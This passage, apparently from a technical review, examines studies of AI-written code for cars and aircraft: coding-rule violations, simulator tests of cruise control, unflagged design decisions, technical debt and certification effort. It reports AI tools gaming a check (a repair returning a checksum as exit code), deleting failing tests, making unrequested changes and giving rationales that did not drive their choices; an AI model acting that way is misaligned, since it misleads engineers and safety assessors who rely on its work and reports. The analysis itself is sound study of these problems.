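int32_t  closing_speed = -2;   // m/s: the vehicle ahead is pulling away
uint32_t brake_above   = 5;    // m/s

if (closing_speed > brake_above) { start_braking(); }
```

On a typical 32-bit processor, C++ converts the closing speed to an unsigned number before comparing it with 5. A closing speed of −2 becomes 4,294,967,294, which is more than 5, so the car brakes behind a vehicle that is pulling away.

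Rule 15.5 of MISRA C:2012 recommends that a function have a single exit, at its end. If a function has several exits, a programmer who later adds a final step, such as recording the brake command, may overlook the paths that leave earlier. Many programmers prefer early exits for rejecting bad input because they find them easier to read. The rule is advisory, but its counterpart in MISRA C++:2008 is required.

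A tool that counts violations gives the two rules equal weight, although breaking the first can cause an accident and breaking the second does no harm by itself.

### Rule violations in generated code

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) used the same prompt to ask five free chat assistants for a C++ program that implements popular checksum algorithms and complies fully with MISRA C++. A checksum is a number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect whether the message changed in transit. Umer checked the programs against the 2008 edition of MISRA C++ with the analysis tool PC-lint Plus.

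None of the programs complied, although they were only 52 to 69 lines long. DeepSeek's program had 13 violations, ChatGPT's 18, Microsoft Copilot's 25, Gemini's 32 and Meta AI's 67. Of the 155 violations in total, 44 were of the rule about signed numbers.

The ranking is weak evidence because each assistant answered only once. DeepSeek's program, which had the fewest violations, did not compile. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line that listed eight bytes of test data, which would not be in the product.

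Each assistant could repair a single violation when Umer quoted the line and the rule, but only ChatGPT found and fixed every violation of the signed-number rule when asked. It fixed all eight in its program, while Gemini fixed five of ten, Meta AI four of 21 and DeepSeek none of five.

Some repairs satisfied the rule without improving the program. Meta AI's test code calculated a checksum and never used it, which breaks a rule against unused values. Its repair returned the checksum as the program's exit code. Operating systems conventionally treat any exit code other than zero as a failure, so a successful run would now usually look like a failed one.

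In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Öztop (2026) gave six assistants more detailed requests in December 2025, again demanding full compliance. The easier task was a CRC16 checksum with every parameter specified. The harder one was COBS encoding, which removes all zero bytes from a message so that a zero can mark its end, and requires careful writing into a buffer. Each assistant did each task three times in C, and Öztop did not count violations in the test code.

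| Assistant | CRC16: violations per program | COBS: violations per program | COBS: programs that worked at first, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 |
| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2 |

On the harder task, Claude's programs had the fewest violations and the lowest success rate. Öztop suspects that Claude sacrificed correct logic to follow the coding standard. But four of the other models each produced only one more working program than Claude, so the difference could also be due to chance. The table does show that a low violation count doesn't mean a program works.

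Early exits accounted for 68 of the 132 violations on the harder task. Öztop considered three others critical. These involved pointer arithmetic that could produce an invalid memory address, and all three were in decoders that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had added although the request was only for an encoder.

*Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* describes a larger experiment, with 26 C++ tasks, four models and 20 runs per condition. The researchers checked the programs against all of the MISRA C++:2023 guidelines. At first the models' code had 23 to 29 violations per thousand lines, mostly of an advisory rule against using C++'s standard names for integer types.

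The researchers then gave each model short instructions about the three, five or ten rules it broke most often. Violations fell by 44% to 83%, reaching about four per thousand lines for GPT-5 and o3. The models also broke fewer of the rules that the instructions left out. Most programs passed their tests about as often as before, but the pass rate fell significantly for GPT-4.1 with three rules and for o3 with ten. Spelling out a few rules evidently reduces violations, whereas simply demanding full compliance did not produce it in Umer's test.

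Umer's five programs had about 490 violations per thousand lines, roughly twenty times the rate for the models in the larger experiment before they received any instructions. The two experiments used different editions of the rules, different tasks and different ways of counting, so this gap does not mean that the models were twenty times worse. A violation rate means little without these details.

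A more useful measure would count only programs that are both compliant and correct. In *CertiCoder*, Gou, Yao and colleagues use such a measure for C. The small Qwen2.5-Coder models they tested scored close to zero on it until they received special training on individual rules.

### Code that scored better than the engineers' own

Generated code can violate fewer coding rules than engineers' production code. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) compared code written by models and by engineers for 822 functions from the production software of AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. It counted violations of coding patterns based on MISRA and on AUTOSAR, an industry standard for car software. In C, the engineers' functions averaged 2.45 violations, while the models' averages ranged from 1.22 to 1.80. In C++, the engineers did better, averaging 0.84 violations against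 the models' 1.25 to 2.88.

Zinovyeva and colleagues do not conclude that the models write better C. Their checkers are simple text searches, so code scores better when its precautions are visible inside the function. For example, when a function receives the memory address of the latest radar message, a model typically adds a check that the address is valid. An engineer who knows that the calling function has already checked it may omit the check, and the search then counts a violation.

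The extra check also takes up memory and makes it harder to work out the longest the function can take to run, which matters when a brake command is due within milliseconds. Zinovyeva and colleagues did not run the functions or test whether they met the requirements in the prompt.

Nine AUMOVIO developers tried the assistant on their own work for two weeks. One reported that its code always conformed to the rules, and five said it did most of the time. The developers also ran the checking tool on code that people had written.

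General rules also omit conventions specific to a particular vehicle. In Scania trucks, a scheduler runs each software module every ten milliseconds, and the modules exchange data through a few permitted functions. Amilon and colleagues wrote 17 additional rules for such modules, partly because model-written code had broken these conventions. One rule lets a module call only the outside functions on its list, and another fixes the order of those calls. A module that tries to show a warning before setting up the warning system would break the second rule but no MISRA rule.

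### Driving functions in a simulator

It is harder to test whether code meets its requirements, because the code has to run in something like real traffic. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a model write an adaptive cruise control in C++. The function received the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's own motion and returned throttle and brake commands. They chose Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model small enough to run on a company's own computer, because car makers are reluctant to send their code elsewhere.

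Each version went through four checks:

1. The function had the expected name and was in the right place.
2. The program compiled.
3. The analysis tool Cppcheck, which covers part of MISRA, found no violations.
4. The program passed its unit tests, which run a small piece of code with known inputs and compare the results.

After a failure, the model received an error report and tried again. For unit tests, Kirchner and Knoll recommend withholding the details so that the model cannot tailor its code to the tests. They ran the process three times, and the model needed 16.3 attempts on average to pass all four checks. Unit tests accounted for eight of these attempts and Cppcheck for 4.3.

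The three finished functions then controlled a car in CARLA, a traffic simulator, as it followed a vehicle that behaved randomly. They had to keep a distance of about ten metres and accelerate or brake at less than 5 m/s², except in an emergency. All three stayed within the acceleration and braking limit and mostly kept the car eight to twelve metres behind the other vehicle.

The experiment shows that even a small model can produce a working controller if automatic checks reject its failures, but not that such a controller is safe. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of only 4/5 that the next attempt succeeds after three successes out of three. The required distance of ten metres is also short, equal to a one-second gap at 36 km/h but only a third of a second at 108 km/h.

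The braking limit leaves little room for delay. In the earlier example, a car cuts in 15 metres ahead and the gap closes at ten metres per second. Braking at 5 m/s² removes that speed difference in two seconds, during which the gap shrinks by

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

This leaves five metres, and the half-second delay from the ten-reading average uses up exactly that distance. A simulation with only one vehicle ahead would probably miss the fault, however randomly that vehicle behaved, because no other vehicle cuts in.

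*Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) tested Python code from six models in the esmini simulator. The team, from Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities, asked each model to write four driving functions, 20 times each. In three of the test scenarios, another vehicle cuts in and immediately slows down while the car is travelling at 40, 80 or 120 km/h. An attempt succeeded only if the code passed every scenario for its function without manual corrections.

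GPT-4 did best on every function, but its success rate fell steeply as the tasks became harder. In 20 attempts at each function, it succeeded 20 times at braking above a set speed, 18 times at moving to the right-hand lane, six times at adaptive cruise control and once at changing lanes to avoid a collision. The other five models together succeeded in four of 100 attempts at adaptive cruise control and in none at the evasive lane change.

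Many of the weaker models' programs did not run, and these pose little danger because nobody can install them. GPT-4's failures are more worrying because its code usually ran. In some cases the code used a poor value for the safe distance or the time to collision, and the car changed lanes too late. Nouri and colleagues had left these values out of the request to avoid steering the models towards one solution. An engineer would take them from regulations or from the company's experience.

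Most of the models also made a mistake in calculating the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero, and dividing by zero stopped the program. A cruise control tries to match the speed of the vehicle ahead, so the program would fail once it reached that speed.

More context in the request can help models write correct code. In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel and Zolfaghari (2025) gave several models a one-line request, then added a standard catalogue of vehicle signals, and finally added a skeleton of the program. The generated code often referred to things that did not exist. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced a correct solution, and only when given both the catalogue and the skeleton.

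### Small tests and ageing models

These experiments are small, and most of the models are old. Nouri and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, and its success rates are a poor guide to how well the agents that Wu and colleagues tested in 2026 perform. The studies of car software reviewed in *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) also relied largely on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and smaller models of that period.

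Newer publications don't always use newer models. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) used 5,000 C tasks with weaknesses relevant to embedded systems, but its models included CodeLlama 7B, from 2023. Analysis tools and examples of earlier repairs reduced the share of CodeLlama's programs with security defects from 49% to 19%. Zinovyeva and colleagues, in a paper published in October 2026, used Qwen3-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon Nova Pro. One reason is slow publication, and another is confidentiality, which pushes manufacturers towards models they can run themselves. Results for smaller models may therefore be closer to industrial practice than they seem.

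Results also vary greatly between tasks in the same field. *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification* reports on 800 programs that ten models wrote for each of three car modules. The programs behaved as specified in 540 cases for one module, 59 for another and 46 for the last. In a preliminary experiment in 2026, Amilon and colleagues had two popular models write modules for Scania trucks from precise specifications, and obtained versions that passed every check. This is encouraging, but engineers had first written in a formal language what each module must do, which is a large part of the work.

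Evidence from outside the car industry is thinner. For industrial controllers, Zinovyeva and colleagues cite LLM4PLC, a 2024 system that combined additional training with repeated checking and raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. Umer's study has the closest link to aircraft, because DO-178C requires a coding standard and MISRA C++ can serve as one. However, the study's checksum program is very different from flight control software.

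### A radar that stops replying

The thresholds that GPT-4 chose were design decisions, and nobody had asked it to make them. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a controller that keeps a safe distance, using radar readings that arrive twenty times a second. The request does not specify what should happen if the radar stops replying. The model returns this function, which runs every 50 milliseconds:

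```c
void control_step(void)
{
    float gap;

    if (radar_read(&gap)) {      /* true if a new reading has arrived */
        last_gap = gap;
    }
    set_brake(braking_for(last_gap));
}
```

If no reading arrives, the function uses the previous one. This is reasonable for a single lost reading, but the code doesn't limit how long the function can keep using an old reading.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres apart, and the radar fails just as the vehicle ahead starts to brake at 5 m/s². The gap shrinks by 2.5t² metres in t seconds, so it closes after four seconds. Unless the driver intervenes, the car then hits the vehicle ahead with a speed difference of 20 metres per second, while the software is still using a gap of 40 metres in its calculations.

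The model could have written something else, and each alternative has its own danger.

| What the code does without a reading | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Waits until one arrives | The last throttle or brake command stays in force |
| Keeps the last distance | The car brakes too late |
| Assumes that the road is clear | The car accelerates towards the vehicle ahead |
| Assumes a distance of zero | The car brakes hard with traffic close behind |
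| Warns the driver and hands over after a time limit | The driver may not react in time |

The last option is probably the best of these, but someone still has to choose the time limit, which is a safety decision even though the limit looks like any other constant in the code. If both vehicles brake at 5 m/s², the driver must start braking within about 1.3 seconds (40/30) of the vehicle ahead. A time limit of 0.2 seconds leaves the driver 1.1 seconds to react, and a limit of 0.5 seconds leaves 0.8.

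The same question arises in aircraft for an automatic landing function that gets the aircraft's height from a radio altimeter. The developers might decide that the software should warn the pilots and disengage after 0.2 seconds without a reading. If this behaviour is not specified in a higher-level requirement, it is a derived requirement. Under DO-178C, the developers should then record it, give the reason for it and pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

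The assessors are involved because a programmer usually cannot tell from the code whether disengaging is safe. That depends on how low the aircraft is, whether a second altimeter is working and how quickly the pilots can take over. The assessors may accept the requirement, change it or ask for another sensor.

None of this happens if nobody notices that a decision was made. The distance controller passes its tests because the simulated radar always replies, and it can comply with every MISRA rule. The traceability links look complete in both directions because every requirement has code that implements it, and the line that stores the last reading seems to be part of keeping a safe distance. The safety assessors receive no derived requirement and never learn that the car can rely on a reading that is minutes old.

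Programmers also overlook such decisions, as the ten-reading average shows, but writing the code line by line gives them a chance to think about the radar. An engineer who receives a finished program from a model has to find the decisions afterwards. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025), which examines model-written software for machine learning on small devices, also reports that many failures were silent or hard to trace.

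Umer's experiment contains a real example, though Umer does not discuss it. Gemini and Meta AI both wrote a CRC-8 checksum function, which depends on a constant that the request did not specify. Gemini used 07 and Meta AI used 31, both in hexadecimal. Both are valid CRC-8 functions, but they give different results for nearly every message. If the radar used one and the brake controller the other, the controller would reject almost everything the radar sent. Öztop's request for CRC16 specified the constant, so the assistants did not have to choose one.

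A more capable model might well add a sensible time limit to the distance controller without being told to. The limit would still be a derived requirement and would need a safety review. Teams can search for such decisions by checking, for each input, what the code does if that input is missing, late, frozen or out of range. They can also switch off the simulated radar during a test, which neither Kirchner and Knoll nor Nouri and colleagues report doing.

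## Technical debt and approval after a change

A controller can respond correctly when its radar stops sending data and still be hard to change. Technical debt means shortcuts in code that work now but make later changes harder or riskier. The term compares these shortcuts to borrowed money because a programmer saves an hour today, and everyone who changes that code afterwards spends a little extra time, like interest on a loan. A defect, by contrast, can cause trouble even if nobody changes the code again.

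*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both technical debt and defects. Claude added a variable called `filename` to Stirling-PDF, an open-source program for working with PDF files, but nothing in the program used it. The program still worked, but the variable was a trivial amount of debt because anyone reading the code had to figure out whether it mattered. A maintainer removed it the next day. In Firecrawl, a tool that collects web pages, the coding agent Devin introduced a defect by passing on a value called `cache` that the function had never defined. The function stops with an error whenever it reaches that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

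Some shortcuts are harder to classify. In ArchiveBox, which saves copies of web pages, Claude Code wrote a step that loads a file and silently ignores any error. This does no harm while the file is intact. In a brake controller, the same shortcut could hide a failed sensor reading, which would be a defect if the software had to react to that failure.

### Issues in 302,579 commits

Liu and colleagues collected 302,579 commits (recorded changes to a project's files) from 6,299 fairly popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each commit had a label showing that GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin wrote it or helped write it. The researchers ran static-analysis tools on the files before and after each commit, and attributed a warning to the commit only if the warning was new and on a line that the commit had changed.

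They found 484,366 such issues.

| Kind of issue | Number introduced | Share | Most frequent type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | one handler that catches every kind of error |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | an undefined variable |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | a file path that may include unchecked input |

A code smell makes code harder to understand or change without necessarily making it wrong. Liu and colleagues count all three kinds of issue as technical debt. But an undefined variable is a defect, so code smells are the closest measure of debt in the narrower sense.

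Overall, 9.1% of commits introduced at least one issue, with rates ranging from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. The commits that introduced issues averaged more than 17 each. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the assistants, because developers may use each one for different kinds of work.

Of the 464,900 issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the project's latest version. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). Perhaps maintainers remove most issues quickly or not at all, although the older and newer issues also come from different projects and versions of the assistants. One long-lived issue is a web request without a time limit, which Devin added to a search tool in December 2024. The program may wait forever if the remote service never replies.

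The true survival rate may be slightly higher, because an issue also counted as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file. But some of the issues were false alarms, including 14 of the 99 that two of the researchers checked by hand.

The study covers only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, not C or C++. It also misses any AI-written code that developers committed without a label. Static analysis cannot detect a poor overall design or missing tests, and these forms of debt may create more work later than an unused variable does.

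Liu and colleagues left out a human baseline because unlabelled commits may also contain AI-written code. Their results therefore show that AI-written code introduces debt and that some of it stays, but not that people would have left less. Earlier research they cite found that code smells in human-written software also tend to stay for a long time.

### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

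In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it and compared how much each group changed over the same months, so a trend that affected all the projects equally would cancel out.

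In the first month after adopting an AI coding tool, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. That gain disappeared after two months, but the projects had lasting increases in static-analysis warnings (30% on average) and code complexity (42%). The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could be due to chance.

These are totals for whole projects, and larger projects naturally have more warnings. Once He and colleagues adjusted for size and pace of development, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity fell to 9%. Cursor users mostly seem to have produced more code with the usual rate of warnings. A manufacturer of safety-critical software still has to verify every extra line, so the amount of code matters even if its quality is average.

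Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the comparison is with ordinary practice, not purely human work. The tools dated from 2024 and 2025, and most of the projects were in TypeScript, Python or JavaScript.

### What developers report

*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. Of those surveyed, 43.1% had come across duplicated code from AI tools and 31.4% excessive unused code. One respondent described a six-stage approval system whose first version came from an AI model. Changing a single value meant changing it in six places.

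All 20 interviewees had seen an AI tool make changes they had not asked for. Sixteen had struggled to find out why a piece of AI-written code was the way it was. This is a serious problem in safety-critical software because someone has to explain each derived requirement to the safety assessors. One survey respondent reported that an assistant had deleted a set of failing tests, which in an approved product would mean deleting evidence.

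The respondents were volunteers who answered from memory and chose from a list of problems. The percentages show that developers are familiar with these problems but don't measure how much debt there is.

Developers sometimes admit to technical debt in code comments. *TODO* (2026) examined 81 such comments that mention AI tools. A smaller share concerned design than is usual for these admissions, and a larger share concerned unfinished requirements and postponed tests. A team following DO-178C could not simply postpone its tests. Duplicated or needlessly complicated code could be approved more easily, since it can satisfy its requirements and pass every test.

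### Why debt costs more in approved software

The maintainer of Stirling-PDF could delete an unused variable without further work. Approval of aircraft software, however, applies to one exact version and depends on the evidence for that version. According to the *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the approved design includes at least the requirements, the design description, the source code, the executable program, an index of the exact configuration and a summary of what the project accomplished. Deleting one line changes the source code and the index, and possibly the executable.

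Changing safety-critical software starts with a change impact analysis. EASA expects one from any manufacturer that modifies software approved under an earlier edition of DO-178. The analysis establishes what the change affects and what verification will show that the software still works as intended and complies. The manufacturer then does that verification and summarises the analysis in its certification documents.

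The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), which is non-binding advice, lists what to consider after a change: requirements, design, code, interfaces, configuration data, the processor and the development tools, even if the only change is a new version of a tool. It also covers items that the change affects but does not modify. For example, making the software warn pilots earlier may affect the cockpit display even though nobody has edited the display's code.

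If a module has few connections to the rest of the program, the team may be able to use an impact analysis to show that a change inside it cannot affect anything else, and so repeat only some of the tests. Technical debt makes this harder to show, because the analyst has to find every copy of a duplicated calculation and follow every path through complicated code. Tightly connected components, which 36.5% of the developers in Jahan and colleagues' survey had seen in AI-written code, also make it harder to rule out effects elsewhere in the program.

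### Dead and deactivated code

DO-178C also restricts code that has no purpose. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that the standard uses "extraneous code" for any code present because of an error, whether or not it can run. Dead code is extraneous code that is in the executable but can never run. The team should remove extraneous code. It may leave the code in the source files only if it shows that the code is absent from the executable and has procedures to keep it out of future releases.

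Developers leave deactivated code in a program on purpose. An aircraft maker might use the same program in two models, only one of which has a second altimeter. The code for the second altimeter traces to a requirement, but it must not run in the model without that altimeter. Johnson writes in *Software Development* that DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, required the design description to explain how the team ensures this.

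A later change can make it possible for code that previously could not run to execute. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes the accidental execution of untested code as a significant risk. Coverage analysis, which records which parts of a program the tests run, helps teams find untested code.

Duplicated code is not extraneous as long as the program uses every copy, but NASA's software handbook warns that duplication often leads to dead code when someone later changes the program. It also advises teams to remove dead code themselves rather than rely on the compiler.

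Teams that use AI models may often have to deal with unused code. In the commits that Liu and colleagues examined, unused variables, parameters and imports accounted for at least 70,000 issues, about one in seven. A C compiler would normally leave an unused variable out of the executable, but a reviewer would still have to check whether some intended behaviour is missing, as with the unused parameters in generated C functions.

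### A small change to a landing function

Suppose regulators have approved the automatic landing function described earlier, which warns the pilots and disengages after 0.2 seconds without an altimeter reading. The safety assessors now want a limit of 0.1 seconds when the last reading was below 100 feet. An engineer passes this request to a model, and the resulting code contains two functions:

```c
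bool altimeter_lost(uint32_t age_ms)      /* the original */
{
    return age_ms > 200u;
}

bool altimeter_lost_at(uint32_t age_ms, float last_height_ft)
{
    if (last_height_ft < 100.0f) {
        return age_ms > 100u;
    }
    return age_ms > 200u;
}
```

The model has also edited the warning and the disengagement so that both use the second function. The new behaviour is correct, but nothing uses the first function any more, and the 200-millisecond limit now appears in two places.

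| Evidence | Why the new limit invalidates it | What the unused function adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | It assumes 0.2 seconds at every height | Nothing, unless someone uses the function again |
| Requirements and traceability | The old requirement is out of date, and the new function has no links | A link to a requirement that the function no longer implements |
| Design description | It leaves out the new function and its use of height | A function that the team must remove or explain |
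| Code review | The record covers the previous source code | A question about whether someone kept it on purpose |
| Tests and their results | The results are for the previous program, and no test covers the 100-foot boundary | A test that still passes but checks nothing used in flight |
| Coverage analysis | It does not cover the new branches | Code that runs only in its own test |
| Timing and memory analysis | The check now has more steps | Possibly some wasted memory |
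| Configuration index and final summary | They describe the previous version | A justification, if the function stays |

Most of this work comes from the new limit and would also have been needed if a programmer had made the change by hand. The unused function adds very little work if someone spots it before approval, because the team can just delete it. After approval, deleting it is another change that needs its own impact analysis, and if the function is in the executable, the team also has to build and verify a new version. Technical debt that takes a minute to remove in an open-source project can stay in an aircraft for years because removing it is not worth the extra work.

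The leftover function could also cause a mistake. If another engineer has to shorten the ordinary limit from 200 to 150 milliseconds a year later, they might change the number in `altimeter_lost`, update its test and see it pass, while the limit in flight stays at 200 milliseconds. A test of the complete landing function should catch this, but the smaller test would look like evidence that the change had worked.

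### Using models to remove debt

AI models can also clean up code. The commits that Liu and colleagues studied removed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they introduced. Some removals may not have been deliberate, since a smell counted as fixed if it was gone after the commit for any reason. But the same commits introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about one and a half security issues for every one they fixed. That would be a bad trade in a brake controller, because an extra defect can matter far more than a few awkward variable names.

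Developers' experiences are also mixed. When Jahan and colleagues asked for a case in which AI had reduced technical debt or improved quality, 46 of 118 people described refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). When asked about problems, 33 of 109 described having to correct, rewrite or undo AI-written code.

A stronger reply is that models could redo the paperwork. An agent that can read the whole project could look for every use of `altimeter_lost`, draft the impact analysis, update the traceability links and write the missing tests. If this worked, technical debt would be easier for everyone to fix, and manufacturers could remove old code that they now leave alone. Agents in late 2026 can probably do much of this. But no published study seems to have tested whether a model can correctly update the evidence for approved software after a change, so we can only guess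 how much work this would save.

Tests on real hardware would still take as long as before, and a regulator may still want to examine the results. A traceability link is also of little use unless someone has checked that it is true. If a model misreads 0.1 seconds as 1.0 and then writes the requirement, the code and the test, all three will agree and the paperwork will look complete. Reviewers have to do this checking, and they may already have too much to read. One developer whom Jahan and colleagues interviewed had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days, and after two weeks of review had still not opened every file.

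## Which languages and libraries models choose by default

Some of the largest decisions in a generated program take up only a line or two, so a reviewer with thousands of lines to read can easily pass over them. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a program that downloads local speed limits for a cruise control, and names neither a language nor a library. The model might return this:

```python
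import requests

limits = requests.get(SPEED_LIMITS_URL).json()
```

The model has picked Python and Requests, a popular Python library for fetching data over the internet. Both are model defaults. The program also relies on a default behaviour, which is what a language or library does when the programmer specifies nothing. Requests waits indefinitely for a reply unless the programmer sets a time limit, so the program hangs if the server accepts the connection and then sends nothing.

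An engineer can usually prevent a model from choosing an unwanted language or library by naming both in the request. The library's own defaults, such as how long it waits, apply no matter who picked it, and they are harder to spot because they don't appear in the code.

### The same few libraries

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured the default choices of eight models released between late 2022 and late 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-Coder. To study libraries, it used 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that supplies a reference solution for each task. It excluded any task whose description named an external library used in its reference solution. Each model answered each task three times.

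All eight models most often imported the same three libraries: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries in total. The reference solutions used 34, so the tasks probably explain much of the narrow range. Twist and colleagues see the range as a lack of diversity, given that thousands of Python libraries are in wide use.

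The results for NumPy are more informative. The reference solution did not use NumPy in 305 of the 525 tasks, but for 192 of those 305, at least one answer from the eight models imported it. The highest count for a single model was 165. Of the tasks for which a given model imported NumPy, 35% to 45% had a reference solution that did not use it, depending on the model.

A program that imports NumPy unnecessarily may still be correct. One task is to calculate the averages of some lists of random integers, which Python's standard library can do. The extra import does little harm in a short script, but in a safety-critical product someone would have to justify relying on the whole library.

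The instructions also pushed the models towards libraries by requiring them to "choose, import and use at least one external library". Twist and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two models with softer wording. The same libraries dominated when the instructions made a library optional or didn't mention one, and the models used some of them even more often. External imports fell clearly only when the models were instructed to use the standard library unless an external one was strictly necessary, and even then some remained.

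The researchers also asked each of the eight models for the initial code of five larger projects, 100 times per project. Every model used the library SQLAlchemy for a database project in at least 99% of its answers, and every answer for a program that collects web pages used the libraries Requests and BeautifulSoup. The models often passed over newer libraries that were gaining popularity faster. This may be good for safety, since people have had more time to find faults in older libraries. But if two teams ask two different models for independent versions of a program, both versions may use the same library and wait forever for the same reason.

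### Python where it fits badly

Twist and colleagues tested models on six sets of programming tasks whose descriptions named no language. Python appeared in the answers to 90% to 97% of the tasks, depending on the model. The main exception was a set built from comments in Java programs, for which both Claude models used Java more often than Python. Wording that resembles Java documentation can apparently lead a model to choose Java even if it never mentions the language.

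Small exercises suit Python well, so the researchers also described five projects for which they considered it a poor choice:

- a web server that handles many requests at once
- an application with a graphical interface for several operating systems
- a trading platform that must respond very quickly
- a library that runs many tasks in parallel
- a command-line program for system-level work

Python is usually slower than a compiled language such as C, C++ or Rust, and it gives the programmer less control over memory. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript in eight. No model ever used Rust.

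These requests don't mention safety, and a programmer might reasonably start some of the projects in Python and rewrite the slow parts later. The trading platform is probably the most like a brake controller because both must respond in time. GPT-4o-mini wrote it in Python in all 100 answers.

### What models recommend and what they use

When Twist and colleagues asked the same models to list the best languages for each project, the answers were more conventional. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's first recommendation with the language it used most. The last column shows the language it used when told to rank the languages before writing code and to use that ranking.

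| Project | First recommendation | Used most | Used most after ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | Go | JavaScript (73%) | Go (98%) |
| Graphical application | JavaScript | JavaScript (72%) | JavaScript (96%) |
| Trading platform | C++ | Python (100%) | C++ (100%) |
| Parallel tasks | C++ | Python (99%) | Rust (61%) |
| System-level program | C | Python (81%) | C (100%) |

Across all eight models, the language a model recommended first was the one it used most in only seven of 40 cases, a mismatch rate of 83%. One reason may be that the recommendation and the code came from separate conversations, so a model writing code had no record of its recommendation.

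The models' first recommendation matched the most used language much more often when they were asked to reason about the language before writing code. The researchers tried three such instructions on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder, and the two matched in 23 of 30 cases, compared with three of ten with the original request.

The libraries models use match the ones they recommend more closely than the study's statistics suggest. Twist and colleagues found few significant correlations between the order in which a model recommended libraries and how often it used them, but a correlation is hard to detect when a model uses the same library almost every time. For the database project, the correlation was not significant for any model, although all eight recommended SQLAlchemy first and used it in nearly every answer.

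A model may recommend a sensible language for a brake controller when an engineer asks, then later write the code in a different one. Its advice is therefore poor evidence of what its code will use. A rationale the model writes after the code may also be unreliable, since it may give good reasons that did not determine the choice.

A model's choice of language can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which chance has the least effect on which token comes next. At that setting, GPT-4o-mini wrote the web server in JavaScript in 73% of answers and in Python in 27%. Even a result of 100% may not hold when the test is repeated. Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote the library for parallel tasks in C++ all 100 times in the main experiment, but it used Python in more than half of its answers when the researchers repeated the test at four temperatures.

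### When the project has already decided

Most programming adds to existing software. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents. The agents submitted them to 1,832 fairly popular GitHub projects in TypeScript or JavaScript, Python, Go and C#.

The agents imported a library in 29.5% of the pull requests, counting the standard libraries that come with each language, and an external library in 21.8%. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, an external library that the project had not listed before. Since 5,823 pull requests imported an external library and 345 added a dependency, most of the imports must have been of libraries that the projects already used.

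The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, while each model used only a few dozen on the BigCodeBench tasks. Twist and Zhang suggest that the surrounding project and the agents' greater autonomy lead them to use a wider range of libraries. A simpler explanation is that people had already chosen many of those libraries. An agent that adds a page to a website built with the library React will import React, and such imports add up to a long list across 1,832 projects.

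If an existing brake controller's files are in C and its build instructions call a C compiler, an agent that adds a function will almost certainly write it in C. Model defaults have the most influence when a project begins, or when someone asks for a separate program such as a test script. In an existing project, they still affect details that the project doesn't settle, such as how long to wait for the radar.

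The agents stated a version for 75% of the 2,128 dependencies they added. The share was 100% in TypeScript and Go, 82.5% in Python and 46.9% in C#. The study also counted entries such as ">=1.0", which accept any later version. Approved software needs a record of the exact version, so the share of entries that meet this requirement is probably lower.

These results may not apply to embedded systems. The study did not cover C or C++, and the researchers dropped Rust because they could not tell a project's internal packages from external ones.

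### Models of 2026

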